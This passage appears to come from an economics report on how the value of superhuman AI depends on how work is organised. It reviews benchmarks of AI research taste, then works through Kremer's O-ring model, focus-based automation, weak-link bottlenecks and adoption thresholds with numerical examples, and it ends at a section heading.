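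The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time. Other researchers agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. All the other models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the gap arises because the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its motivating question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the remaining 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while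 the models could not.

The human standard is unreliable. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements after discussion, and reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with large score differences. The test also counts any disagreement with the researchers as an error, so a model with much better taste than theirs would sometimes be marked wrong when it was right. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that models do not yet predict researchers' judgements, but the test could not identify superhuman taste.

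Comparing models' ideas with later human research has the same weakness. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but did far worse at matching their concrete approaches. Some of the proposals that didn't match could be good ideas that nobody pursued.

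In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) evaluated the choice of question separately from the design of the study. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with summaries of papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released since January 2026. They still rated most of these models' questions as less valuable than Snyder's. The students did not consistently agree on which questions were better, however, so their ratings are a weak measure of how far behind the models are.

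Models do better when an experiment can test their answers. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for reducing ten well-defined failures in AI models, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each on the same problem. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The comparison does not show how the agents would do against the same researchers if they had months instead of hours.

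*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to measuring taste as AI Futures Project defines it. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so coding skill does not affect the comparison. *TasteVal* measures taste by how much computing power the model saves, so a model that reaches a human expert's score with half the experimental computing power has twice the expert's taste. On eight problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

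The rate of improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. Since December 2025, the best models' computing advantage has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, while their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. If a score rises by five points whenever the computing budget doubles, a five-point lead is worth twice the computing power and a ten-point lead four times as much, so steady gains in score become repeated doublings of the computing advantage. Someone who extrapolated the three-month trend would expect superhuman taste much sooner than someone who extrapolated the scores.

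OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the top score on this test. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the test may measure experimental design more than taste, and that leaked information may have affected the result. Models that design experiments well are still not reliable at whole research jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, on tasks from Epoch AI's work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

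A score of 2.3 times the best expert also does not put Opus 5.5 far above the human range. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the eight problems, or three per problem if each worked on one. The best of three people is typically at about the 79th percentile of the group they come from, which corresponds to 1.4 times the median on AI Futures Project's curve. If computing power saved is a fair measure of taste, the model is at about 3.3 times the median expert, slightly below the 3.7 assumed for the best researcher in a thousand. The confidence interval is 1.6 to 6.2 times the median, and even the upper end is only about 4.3 standard deviations above it, where the exponential and the straight line differ by less than a third.

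## The O-ring model: when qualities multiply

Shockley explained a scientist's output as the product of several of that person's abilities. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, multiplied the quality of tasks that different people perform. The theory is named after the O-rings, or rubber seals, on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because the O-rings malfunctioned in cold weather. Similarly, clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price, and bad marketing can ruin a company whose design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

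In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. The value of a superhuman system therefore depends on the other tasks in the process and on who performs them.

### Ten tasks

Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where n is the number of tasks, each performed by one worker. The quality of a worker, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that can be expected to survive that worker's task. The amount of capital is k, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off the product's value. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, much as Rosen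 did for singers.

Suppose a product requires ten tasks and the amount of capital is fixed.

| Quality of the ten tasks | Share of maximum output |
|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 60% |
| One perfect, nine at 0.95 | 63% |
| Five perfect, five at 0.95 | 77% |
| All at 0.99 | 90% |
| One at 0.50, nine at 0.95 | 32% |

Perfecting one task adds 3 percentage points, while raising all ten to 0.99 adds about 30. An AI system that performs the whole process and gets slightly better at every step can be worth far more than a specialist that perfects one step.

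When quality is a probability of success, improving a task already at 0.95 can raise output by only about 5%, because 1/0.95 is 1.053. This limit holds however far the system performing the task is above the best human.

Improving some tasks also makes the others matter more. In a job with ten tasks, raising the tenth from 0.95 to 1 adds 3 points if the other nine are at 0.95, but 5 points if they are perfect. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor used Kremer's model to argue that automation raises the value of the tasks humans still do.

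### Why good workers end up together

A careful worker is worth more among careful colleagues, who are less likely to ruin the work. For example, a product might require two tasks and be worth $100 if both are done perfectly. Two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have a quality of 0.6. If workers of equal quality pair up, the pairs produce $81 and $36, a total of $117. Mixed pairs produce $54 each, a total of $108.

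Competition leads to the first arrangement. A firm that already employs a 0.9 worker gains $27 by filling its other job with a second 0.9 worker rather than a 0.6 worker. A firm that employs a 0.6 worker gains only $18 from the same choice, so the first firm outbids it.

Pay then rises faster than skill. Leaving capital aside, the wage in Kremer's model is

w = B × qⁿ

In the two-task example, the better workers earn $40.50 each and the weaker ones $18, so being 1.5 times as good brings 2.25 times the pay. With ten tasks, workers at 0.99 earn 51% more than workers at 0.95, although they are only 4% better. Capital widens the gap, because firms give more equipment to people who are less likely to waste it. The exponent on quality rises from n to n/(1 − α), so with α at one-third, the pay gap in the ten-task example grows to 86%.

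Output per worker differs by as much as pay does, but the difference comes from the quality of the whole team. If a 0.99 worker replaced one worker in a team of 0.95 workers, output would rise by only 4%. Pay in such firms is therefore a poor guide to how much one excellent worker or machine would add to an ordinary team.

Kremer's evidence consists of broad patterns that fit the model but don't directly test whether qualities multiply. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. In the early twentieth century, one cotton mill worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China, using the same equipment. Kremer accepts that each pattern could have other causes. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a 2026 episode of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, the hosts suggest some for the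 difference in secretaries' pay, including norms of fairness and profit sharing. They find the model fairly convincing for firms but doubt it is the main reason some countries are richer than others.

### Quality without a ceiling

The formula has very different implications if q can exceed one, which Kremer allows in a footnote. Suppose one task has a quality of 1 and the other nine have a quality of 0.95, so that output is 0.63. If the first task becomes ten times as good, output rises tenfold to 6.3. The other nine tasks still reduce output by 37%, but the elasticity of value with respect to the first task's quality is 1, however good it becomes.

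The version with a ceiling suits work with a definite standard, such as dispensing a prescription, landing a plane or etching a computer chip, while the version without one suits work where some successes can be worth far more than others, such as choosing a research question or designing a product. Many processes contain both kinds of work. A drug company that finds a molecule ten times as useful gets ten times the value from the same factory, whereas eliminating all defects in a factory with a quality of 0.95 adds about 5%.

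The tenfold gain also depends on multiplication being the right formula. Under the harmonic mean, the other nine tasks would cap the gain.

Value can keep rising even when the quality of each task has a ceiling, because more reliable workers can attempt more complicated products. Kremer lets firms choose the number of tasks in their product, and finds that firms with better workers choose products with more tasks. This fits the tendency of rich countries to specialise in complicated products like aircraft, and poor countries in simpler ones like textiles.

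If the value of perfect work per task were proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, a perfectly made hundred-task product would be worth about three times as much per task as a ten-task one.

| Quality of every task | Value per worker with ten tasks | Best number of tasks | Value per worker with the best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 50 | 4.3 |
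| 0.999 | 3.1 | 500 | 13.6 |

Raising quality from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 9% to value per worker if the product takes ten tasks, but more than triples it if the firm is free to choose its product. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent doing a long job in which every step has to go right. If the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, it can finish jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

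The square root is only an assumption. If nobody had a use for products with more than 50 tasks, improving from 0.99 to perfection could add at most 65% to their value. For highly reliable systems, the shape of the value curve therefore depends mainly on whether more complicated work is worth doing.

### Automating part of a job

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to the tasks within one person's job. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how the model works. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. A firm can instead rent a machine that performs a task at a fixed quality, m, for a rent of r. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the rest, so output changes from

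(ah/n)ⁿ to m^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who no longer has to handle scheduling and can focus more on a difficult negotiation.

Even a machine that is worse than the worker at a task can raise output, because the worker can then focus on the other tasks. In a ten-task job, automating the first task increases output if the machine is at least 39% as good as the worker was, before counting the machine's rent. This threshold rises with each task the machine takes over, because the worker gets better at those that remain. When only one is left, the worker spends all day on it and performs it ten times as well as at the start. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb points out that a machine has to beat this more focused person.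 A system that outperforms the best professionals when they divide their time among ten tasks might still be worse than they are when they can concentrate on one.

The tenfold improvement comes from assuming that quality rises in proportion to time, which is true of few tasks. Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that some doctors would be no better with patients no matter how much time they had. Focus also helps little when quality is a probability of success and the worker already succeeds 95% of the time.

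### Why firms adopt machines in bundles

In the focus model, the machine's quality can improve smoothly while adoption happens all at once. For example, an invented job has three tasks. A worker who performs all three has a quality of 1 at each and produces $100 a day. A machine rents for $200 a day per task. If it takes over one task, the worker's quality at the other two rises to 1.5, and if it takes over two, the worker's quality at the last rises to 3. The table gives the value of output minus the machine's rent, before subtracting the worker's wage.

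| Quality of the machine | No tasks automated | One task automated | Two tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $100 | $70 | $32 |
| 1.3 | $100 | $93 | $107 |
| 1.4 | $100 | $115 | $188 |

The firm automates nothing until the machine's quality reaches about 1.29, then automates two tasks together. Automating only one at that quality would lose money, but each automated task multiplies the value of the others, so the second brings in more money than the first.

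When the firm switches, output jumps from $100 to $500 a day, but value net of costs does not jump, because the extra $400 of output costs $400 in rent. Net value is flat until the switch, then rises steeply as the machine improves. The threshold appears only when output is measured without the machine's cost.

Bundles can also arise for other reasons. For example, workers can learn by doing related tasks, as in *Workflows and Automation*, or there can be savings from letting AI perform several consecutive steps, as in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026).

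### Pay under partial automation

Partial automation can raise pay, because the worker's remaining task affects a more valuable product. Before automation, 1% more of the worker's time in the three-task job improves all three tasks and adds about $3 a day. With two tasks automated at a quality of 1.3, the same extra time improves only one task but adds about $5 a day, because total output is now $507. The value of a little more of the worker's time has risen by about 70%, much less than the fivefold rise in output.

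Whether the worker receives any of that depends on how many other people can do the remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that pay rises when automation removes the simpler tasks of an occupation, since fewer people qualify for the rest. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can enter the occupation, and pay tends to fall. The outcome for workers also depends on how much customers want to buy. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten but customers still want only ten a day in total, nine workers lose their jobs.

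The gain may also disappear once machines can do everything. Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), set out a model in which the value of extra labour grows as fast as output while some tasks still need people. Once machines can perform every task, a worker in the model is worth only the computing power they save, which stays constant even if the economy keeps growing. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that people in O-ring jobs would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost that value. High pay for the last human task therefore doesn't show that machines are far from being able to do it.

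### A superhuman step beside an ordinary one

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* (2024) considers AIs with an IQ of 160 working alongside people with an IQ of 120. It argues that the quality of the result would be closer to 120 because a process is no better than its weakest link. Kremer's formula does not quite imply this. If quality has a ceiling, the result is usually worse than the weakest link. For example, steps with qualities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. If quality has no ceiling, improving the strongest link keeps raising output.

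A doctor's job illustrates both cases. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and 80% of patients follow the treatment they are given. Out of 1,000 patients, 720 then follow the right treatment. A machine that never makes a wrong diagnosis raises this to 800, an increase of 11%, and better diagnosis cannot raise it further. If the doctor uses the time saved to explain the treatment, and 90% of patients follow it, the number rises to 900. More than half of the total gain of 180 patients then comes from the doctor's explanations.

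People may also fail to use a smarter AI's insights, a concern the post raises. For example, if the doctor overrules the machine in half of the cases where only the machine is right, the gain from better diagnosis drops from 80 patients to 40.

Now suppose that superhuman diagnosis means finding diseases years before any doctor could, so that successful treatment adds ten years of life instead of two. With 80% of patients still following their treatment, the total gain rises from 1,440 years of life to 8,000, more than five times as much. The other 20% still reduce the possible benefit by a fifth, but they no longer limit the improvement to 11%. The size of the improvement depends on whether the superhuman step only removes mistakes from existing work or makes a better result possible.

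### Checks, repeats and redesign

The main objection to the O-ring model is that firms can change a fragile process. Suppose workers can check each of the ten tasks before moving on, and repeat any that failed. With a quality of 0.95 and one repeat, a task fails for good only if both attempts fail:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Each task's quality is then 0.9975, and the process reaches 97.5% of its maximum output instead of 60%. This takes only about 5% more work, plus the work of checking. Even if the checks catch only four failures in five, output reaches 89%, almost as much as if every task had a quality of 0.99.

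Checks therefore greatly reduce the value of superhuman reliability. A system that performed all ten tasks perfectly would raise output by 67% without checks, but by only 2.5% with perfect checks and one repeat.

Kremer recognised some of these possibilities. In one version of the model, workers can detect mistakes between stages and avoid wasting further work on defective items. Kremer also describes a backup pilot, which reverses the sorting result. If either pilot can land the plane, two pilots with a quality of 0.9 fail 1% of the time and two with a quality of 0.6 fail 16% of the time, an average of 8.5%. Mixed pairs fail only 4% of the time, so pairing strong pilots with weak ones is better.

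Organisations can also change the whole process. The podcast hosts note that the shuttle was once the only American way to send people into space, and that there are now several, each with different weak links. They expect such alternatives to make the O-ring model less accurate over longer periods and for whole economies. Goldfarb suggests that if machines become good enough at diagnosis, people with shorter training and a better manner with patients could take over much of what doctors now do. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms redraw the boundaries between jobs, sometimes suddenly.

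The objection is strong for work such as software, where a programmer can often run a test, find the mistake and try again. It is weaker where a failure stays hidden until the product is in use, or where nobody can undo the damage, as with a rocket launch. Trying again also helps less when failures are not independent. If a system misdiagnoses a disease because it never learned to recognise it, a second attempt will probably fail too. Superhuman quality is worth most in such cases, because a second opinion from an equally limited system cannot replace it.

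## Weak links: when other inputs cap the gain

If quality has no ceiling, Kremer's multiplication lets one extraordinary step raise output without limit, even if the other steps are ordinary. Many economists think production rarely works that way. They describe tasks as weak links, meaning that a scarce or slowly improving task limits total output however good the others become. The two theories imply different values for a system far above the best people, but people often treat them as one, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) does.

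For example, Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and testing) and multiplies their productivities. The table compares this product with the harmonic mean of the four productivities, which start out equal.

| Stages that improve | Size of improvement | Total output if stages multiply | Total output under the harmonic mean |
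|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 times | 10 times | 1.3 times |
| One | Unlimited | No limit | 1.33 times |
| Three | 10 times | 1,000 times | 3.1 times |
| Three | Unlimited | No limit | 4 times |

The harmonic mean has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that whenever this elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves the total finite. If task outputs are multiplied together instead, the elasticity is exactly one, the threshold at which this ceiling on the total disappears.

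The harmonic mean suits work done in consecutive steps that take time. If each of the four stages takes three months, making one instantaneous shortens the project from twelve months to nine, so it is 1.33 times as fast. Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law. Multiplication fits better when a stage changes how much the result is worth, as the choice of a research question does. The other stages therefore soon limit the gain from a system that asks questions faster, but they may not limit the gain from one that asks better questions.

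### A laboratory with people and machines

Benjamin Jones, who models research tasks as complements, works out how much faster a laboratory progresses when its machines improve. The laboratory has a fixed budget. People can perform every task and machines can perform some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine wherever it produces more per dollar than a person. "Machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The result depends on three quantities:

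- the automation share, or the fraction of tasks that machines perform;
- machine productivity, or how good the machines are at those tasks;
- the strength of the bottlenecks, which is the θ of the generalised mean.

When research machines improve slightly, the percentage increase in the speed of progress equals the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, which leaves about one-third for everything else, so machines that are 1% better speed up progress by about 0.33%. A 1% improvement can never speed up progress by more than 1%, and its effect shrinks as machines improve, because laboratories then spend a smaller share of their budgets on them.

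If machine productivity rises by a multiple λ (lambda) and machines start with a share s of spending, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

gain = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ at −1, the harmonic case, b is one-half and the formula becomes

gain = 1 / [1 − s(1 − 1/√λ)]²

| Machine productivity | Rate of progress | Machines' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
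| Unchanged | 1 | 33% |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 14% |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5% |
| Unlimited | 2.25 times | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement adds about 70% to the rate of progress. Everything after that, up to infinity, adds only another third.

The figure of 2.25 combines two gains of 1.5. In a one-year project, for example, machine work might take four months and human work eight, with a third of the budget going on machines. If the machine work became instantaneous and free, the project would take eight months, a gain of 1.5. The laboratory could also spend the machine budget on 50% more staff, which would cut the human work to five and a third months, another gain of 1.5. The project would then be 2.25 times as fast as it was originally.

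The second gain requires the laboratory to hire more people at the same wage. Benjamin Jones defends the assumption of a fixed wage by noting that research is only about 3% of the economy. But trained researchers are much scarcer than workers in general. If every laboratory tried to expand at once and none could find more staff, only the first gain, of 1.5, would remain.

The limit is also lower if AI is only one of the non-labour inputs. Much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which more capable AI does not improve. If AI performs half of the non-labour tasks, infinite skill at those tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

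Even that would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. Benjamin Jones calculates that 150 years at the higher rate would make living standards about 50 times today's. At 1.8%, they would reach about 15 times today's. This comparison assumes that the faster growth lasts, but the formula gives only the initial jump. Evidence from computer chips and the whole economy suggests that the same percentage rate of progress gets harder to sustain as a field advances, so growth would later slow unless AI or research spending kept rising.

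### Breadth matters more than brilliance

AI can also take over tasks that people perform now. Suppose machines begin with half of all research tasks and a third of the spending, which implies that they are four times as cost-effective as people at what they do. With θ at −1, the model gives these rates of progress:

| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
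|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

If AI had infinite skill at a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress would be at most 4 times as great, and at 90% of the tasks the limit would be 225 times. This limit quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves.

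Even if machines took over every task, the rate of progress would only slightly more than double unless they also got better at those tasks. It would not increase at all if the machines were only as cost-effective as the people they replaced.

Benjamin Jones asks what a tenfold acceleration would take, since the industrial revolution sped up economic growth by roughly 10 to 20 times. If machines took over less than about half of human tasks, no level of skill would be enough. If they took over 60%, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80% only about 10 times. Amodei's millions of geniuses in a data centre would therefore fall short of a tenfold acceleration if more than half of researchers' work had to happen outside a computer.

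How much other inputs limit the gain varies by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so a superhuman system could speed up progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, which take time. Institutions cause other delays. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists some from biology, including ethics approval for studies of people and animals, legal agreements between universities to share data, and the years it takes to train an independent scientist. A brilliant AI biologist would wait as long as anyone else for most of these, although governments and universities could choose to shorten them.

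Benjamin Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck". Research results in different fields are complements, so a very large advance in one field may add little to the total benefit. Curing every cancer, for example, would still leave people exposed to heart disease, stroke and dementia.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceiling depends heavily on θ. If machines account for a third of spending and there is no further automation, unlimited machine productivity multiplies progress by 1.7 when θ is −3, 2.25 when it is −1, 3.4 when it is −0.5 and about 86 when it is −0.1. A negative θ implies that a ceiling exists, but not that it is low.

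The main direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They fitted a formula of this kind to hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences between the people who did the work. θ appeared to be negative in every field, with a median of about −1.

People differ enough in productivity for such a test to be informative. If one of two collaborators is four times as productive as the other, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 times the weaker one's level, the geometric mean is 2 times and the harmonic mean is 1.6 times. But the study estimates how well one person makes up for another, which may differ from how well a machine's skill at one task makes up for slow work at a different task. Like other data on people, the estimate also covers only the human range of ability.

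Benjamin Jones points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take an economist a lifetime, while a computer does it in a minute. Progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much, which he takes as a strong sign of bottlenecks.

This is weaker evidence for a strong bottleneck than it seems, because a small starting share of the work can explain a small effect just as well. Forty years of full-time work is about five million minutes, so the computer is about five million times as fast. If inverting matrices had been 1% of the work of economics, progress would have sped up by only 17% (5,000,000^0.01 ≈ 1.17), even if tasks simply multiplied, with no ceiling. The same objection applies to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because predicting those shapes is one narrow part of designing a drug.

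A better test would use a task that took up much of the work before it became almost free. Particle physics comes closer, because computers transformed several of its central tasks and people still perform a large share of the important ones. Benjamin Jones also suggests experiments in which researchers deliberately vary how well particular tasks in a project are done and measure the effect on the final result.

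### What unlimited software would be worth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and he calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. An essay of the same title notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute, such as which matrix to invert.

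If a group of tasks earns a share s of total output and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, making those tasks unlimited while everything else stays the same multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5 and a share of 2%, this is 1/0.98, or a gain of 2%. Charles Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The table shows both cases, assuming the twenty links start with equal shares.

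| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Output with 17 of 20 links unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 6.7 times |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | about 2,000 times |

The software result is small at every elasticity in the table, mainly because software is a small part of the economy. The result for 17 links is modest only if the elasticity is very low. AI as a whole could add more than the few per cent calculated for software, because it could take over a much larger share of tasks than software now represents.

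Charles Jones's data on computers show how much such expansion can matter. Information technology has earned between about 3% and 4.5% of US value added since 1985, while computing has become vastly cheaper. If its price halved every two years, it fell about a millionfold between 1985 and 2025. With a fixed set of uses and an elasticity of 0.5, spending on computing would have shrunk to about a thousandth of its former share. It did not, probably because firms kept finding new uses for computers. (The comparison exaggerates, since information technology includes services whose prices fell far less than those of chips.)

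Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern over a longer period. They estimate that if machines had improved at their historical rates but only on the tasks already automated in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

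### When the physical world sets the limit

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, instead divide production into intelligence work, which someone could do entirely through a computer, and physical work, which changes things in the world or needs a person to be present. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical, although both require a lot of thought.

In Kording and Marinescu's account, intelligence helps people use physical resources with less waste. A better control system lets a car factory produce more and scrap less, but the factory's machines have a maximum speed. Once no waste remains, more intelligence adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation.

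They combine the output of the two sectors with an elasticity of 0.6. Suppose intelligence work earns 60% of total income, a figure suggested by their observation that about 60% of workers could work remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlimited intelligence would then multiply total output by about 4 if physical output stayed fixed. The limit would be 2.5 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 39 times at 0.8, and there would be no limit above one.

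Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kording and Marinescu take the 0.6 from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The match is poor, since factory workers do physical work as well as use judgement, and capital includes software. The number may not be stable either, because, as Jones and Tonetti note, the elasticity between capital and labour changes once firms respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks.

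Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation mostly shows diminishing returns. It fits a curve that keeps rising slowly as well as one with a ceiling. Research productivity falls by 8 to 10% a year across many fields, and information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. A survey in late 2024 found that AI saved US workers 1.4% of their time on average, but that figure reflects early chatbots that many workers did not use, so it is weak evidence about superhuman systems.

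The ceiling can also rise, because in the model doubling physical output doubles the most that unlimited intelligence can achieve. US firms increased their capital by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. AI might speed this up by designing factories and robots, but Kording and Marinescu stress that physical technology has become cheaper only slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later, while they estimate that the price of using AI halves roughly every six months.

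### Ways around a weak link

Critics of these models argue that firms can make money by removing bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti spread new ideas evenly across all tasks, even though firms have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold back the rest. In Benjamin Jones's model, doubling people's productivity at their remaining tasks would raise the limit from 2.25 to 4.5. The limit would still be finite, and raising it again would require another improvement in the same slow tasks.

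Coey also suggests that AI could make people better at the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. An electrician rewiring an old building might work much faster if an AI had already planned every cable. If such help kept growing in proportion to the AI's capability, the gain would have no ceiling. For most manual work, the help probably stops growing once the plan is perfect, because the electrician still has to pull the cables.

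Producers can also reorganise their work around whatever is abundant. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments for every useful discovery. An AI that identified the 20 most promising would let the same equipment yield five times as many discoveries. If each discovery needed only one experiment to confirm it, the gain would reach 100 times. The need for that last experiment still limits the gain, but the limit is far higher than 2.25. Estimates from past laboratories could miss this, since no laboratory has ever had nearly free reasoning to substitute for experiments. Coey argues more generally that parameters fitted to more than forty years of data may no longer hold once AI arrives.

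New goods could also help if people came to want things that use little physical input. Jones and Tonetti are sceptical, because a new task in a chain of complements is one more thing that can hold up production. They report that many of their model's predictions stayed the same when they added new varieties of goods. The effect also depends on whether buyers will give up physical goods for virtual ones. A video call can replace a business trip, but it is harder to think of a virtual replacement for a house. Kording and Marinescu find that if buyers switch easily enough, with an elasticity of 1.33 in their simulation, more AI keeps raising wages without limit.

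The objection that changes the result most is that AI may take over the bottleneck tasks. Coey proposes adding to the model "digital workers" whose number grows with investment rather than population. McCluskey, on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots to match typical people at general physical work by about 2030. He argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering, because the weak links would no longer be human labour.

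That is right about human labour but too strong about the elasticity. If machines perform every task and all of them improve tenfold, output rises tenfold whatever the elasticity. If they improve at different rates, the slowest still limits output. McCluskey accepts that energy, for instance, would continue to limit growth. Such limits should be looser than the limit from human labour, since investors can build power stations much faster than a population can grow.

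The forecast about robots is less certain than the logic, because McCluskey relies partly on METR's time horizons, which measure work at a computer, and assumes that the trend carries over to physical work. Charles Jones expects some tasks to remain hard to automate for decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten. McCluskey replies that only the tasks that growth requires have to be automated, and building more chip factories doesn't require robot kindergarten teachers.

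Even incomplete automation could make the limit unimportant in practice. If people kept just 1% of the research tasks they perform today, Benjamin Jones's formula would put the ceiling at 22,500 times the current rate of progress.

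## Why value can jump while capability rises smoothly

In the weak-link formulas, a slightly better machine raises output slightly. Real decisions and results are often less gradual. A firm either gives a job to a machine or keeps it with a person, and a proof is either valid or not. A threshold is a level of capability at which value jumps although capability rises smoothly. Thresholds can arise from cost, whether the work succeeds at all, whether people trust a machine enough to stop checking it, and how a firm organises its work. In many cases only the use of the machine jumps, while its value climbs steeply from zero.

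### When a machine becomes worth using

In Benjamin Jones's laboratory, a machine gets a task only if its output per dollar at least matches a person's. If the machine produces m units an hour at a cost of µ, and the person produces H units an hour at a wage of w, this adoption condition is

m/µ ≥ H/w

Suppose a translator produces 10 pages an hour for $50, and a machine whose pages are just as good costs $20 an hour. The machine has to produce at least 4 pages an hour to be worth using.

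| Machine's pages per hour | Machine's cost for ten pages | Saving compared with the translator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $67 | None, so the translator keeps the work |
| 4 | $50 | $0 |
| 5 | $40 | $10 |
| 8 | $25 | $25 |
| 40 | $5 | $45 |

At 4 pages an hour, the machine goes from doing none of the work to doing all of it, but the saving is still zero. The value curve therefore has a kink at the threshold rather than a step. Value then rises quickly and flattens out, because the machine can never save more than the translator's $50. (Gans and Goldfarb's bundled adoption has the same kink.)

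The threshold also depends on prices. If the machine's hourly cost halves, 2 pages an hour are enough. A sudden rise in use can therefore follow a price cut, so it is not by itself evidence that capability has jumped.

### Work that either succeeds or fails

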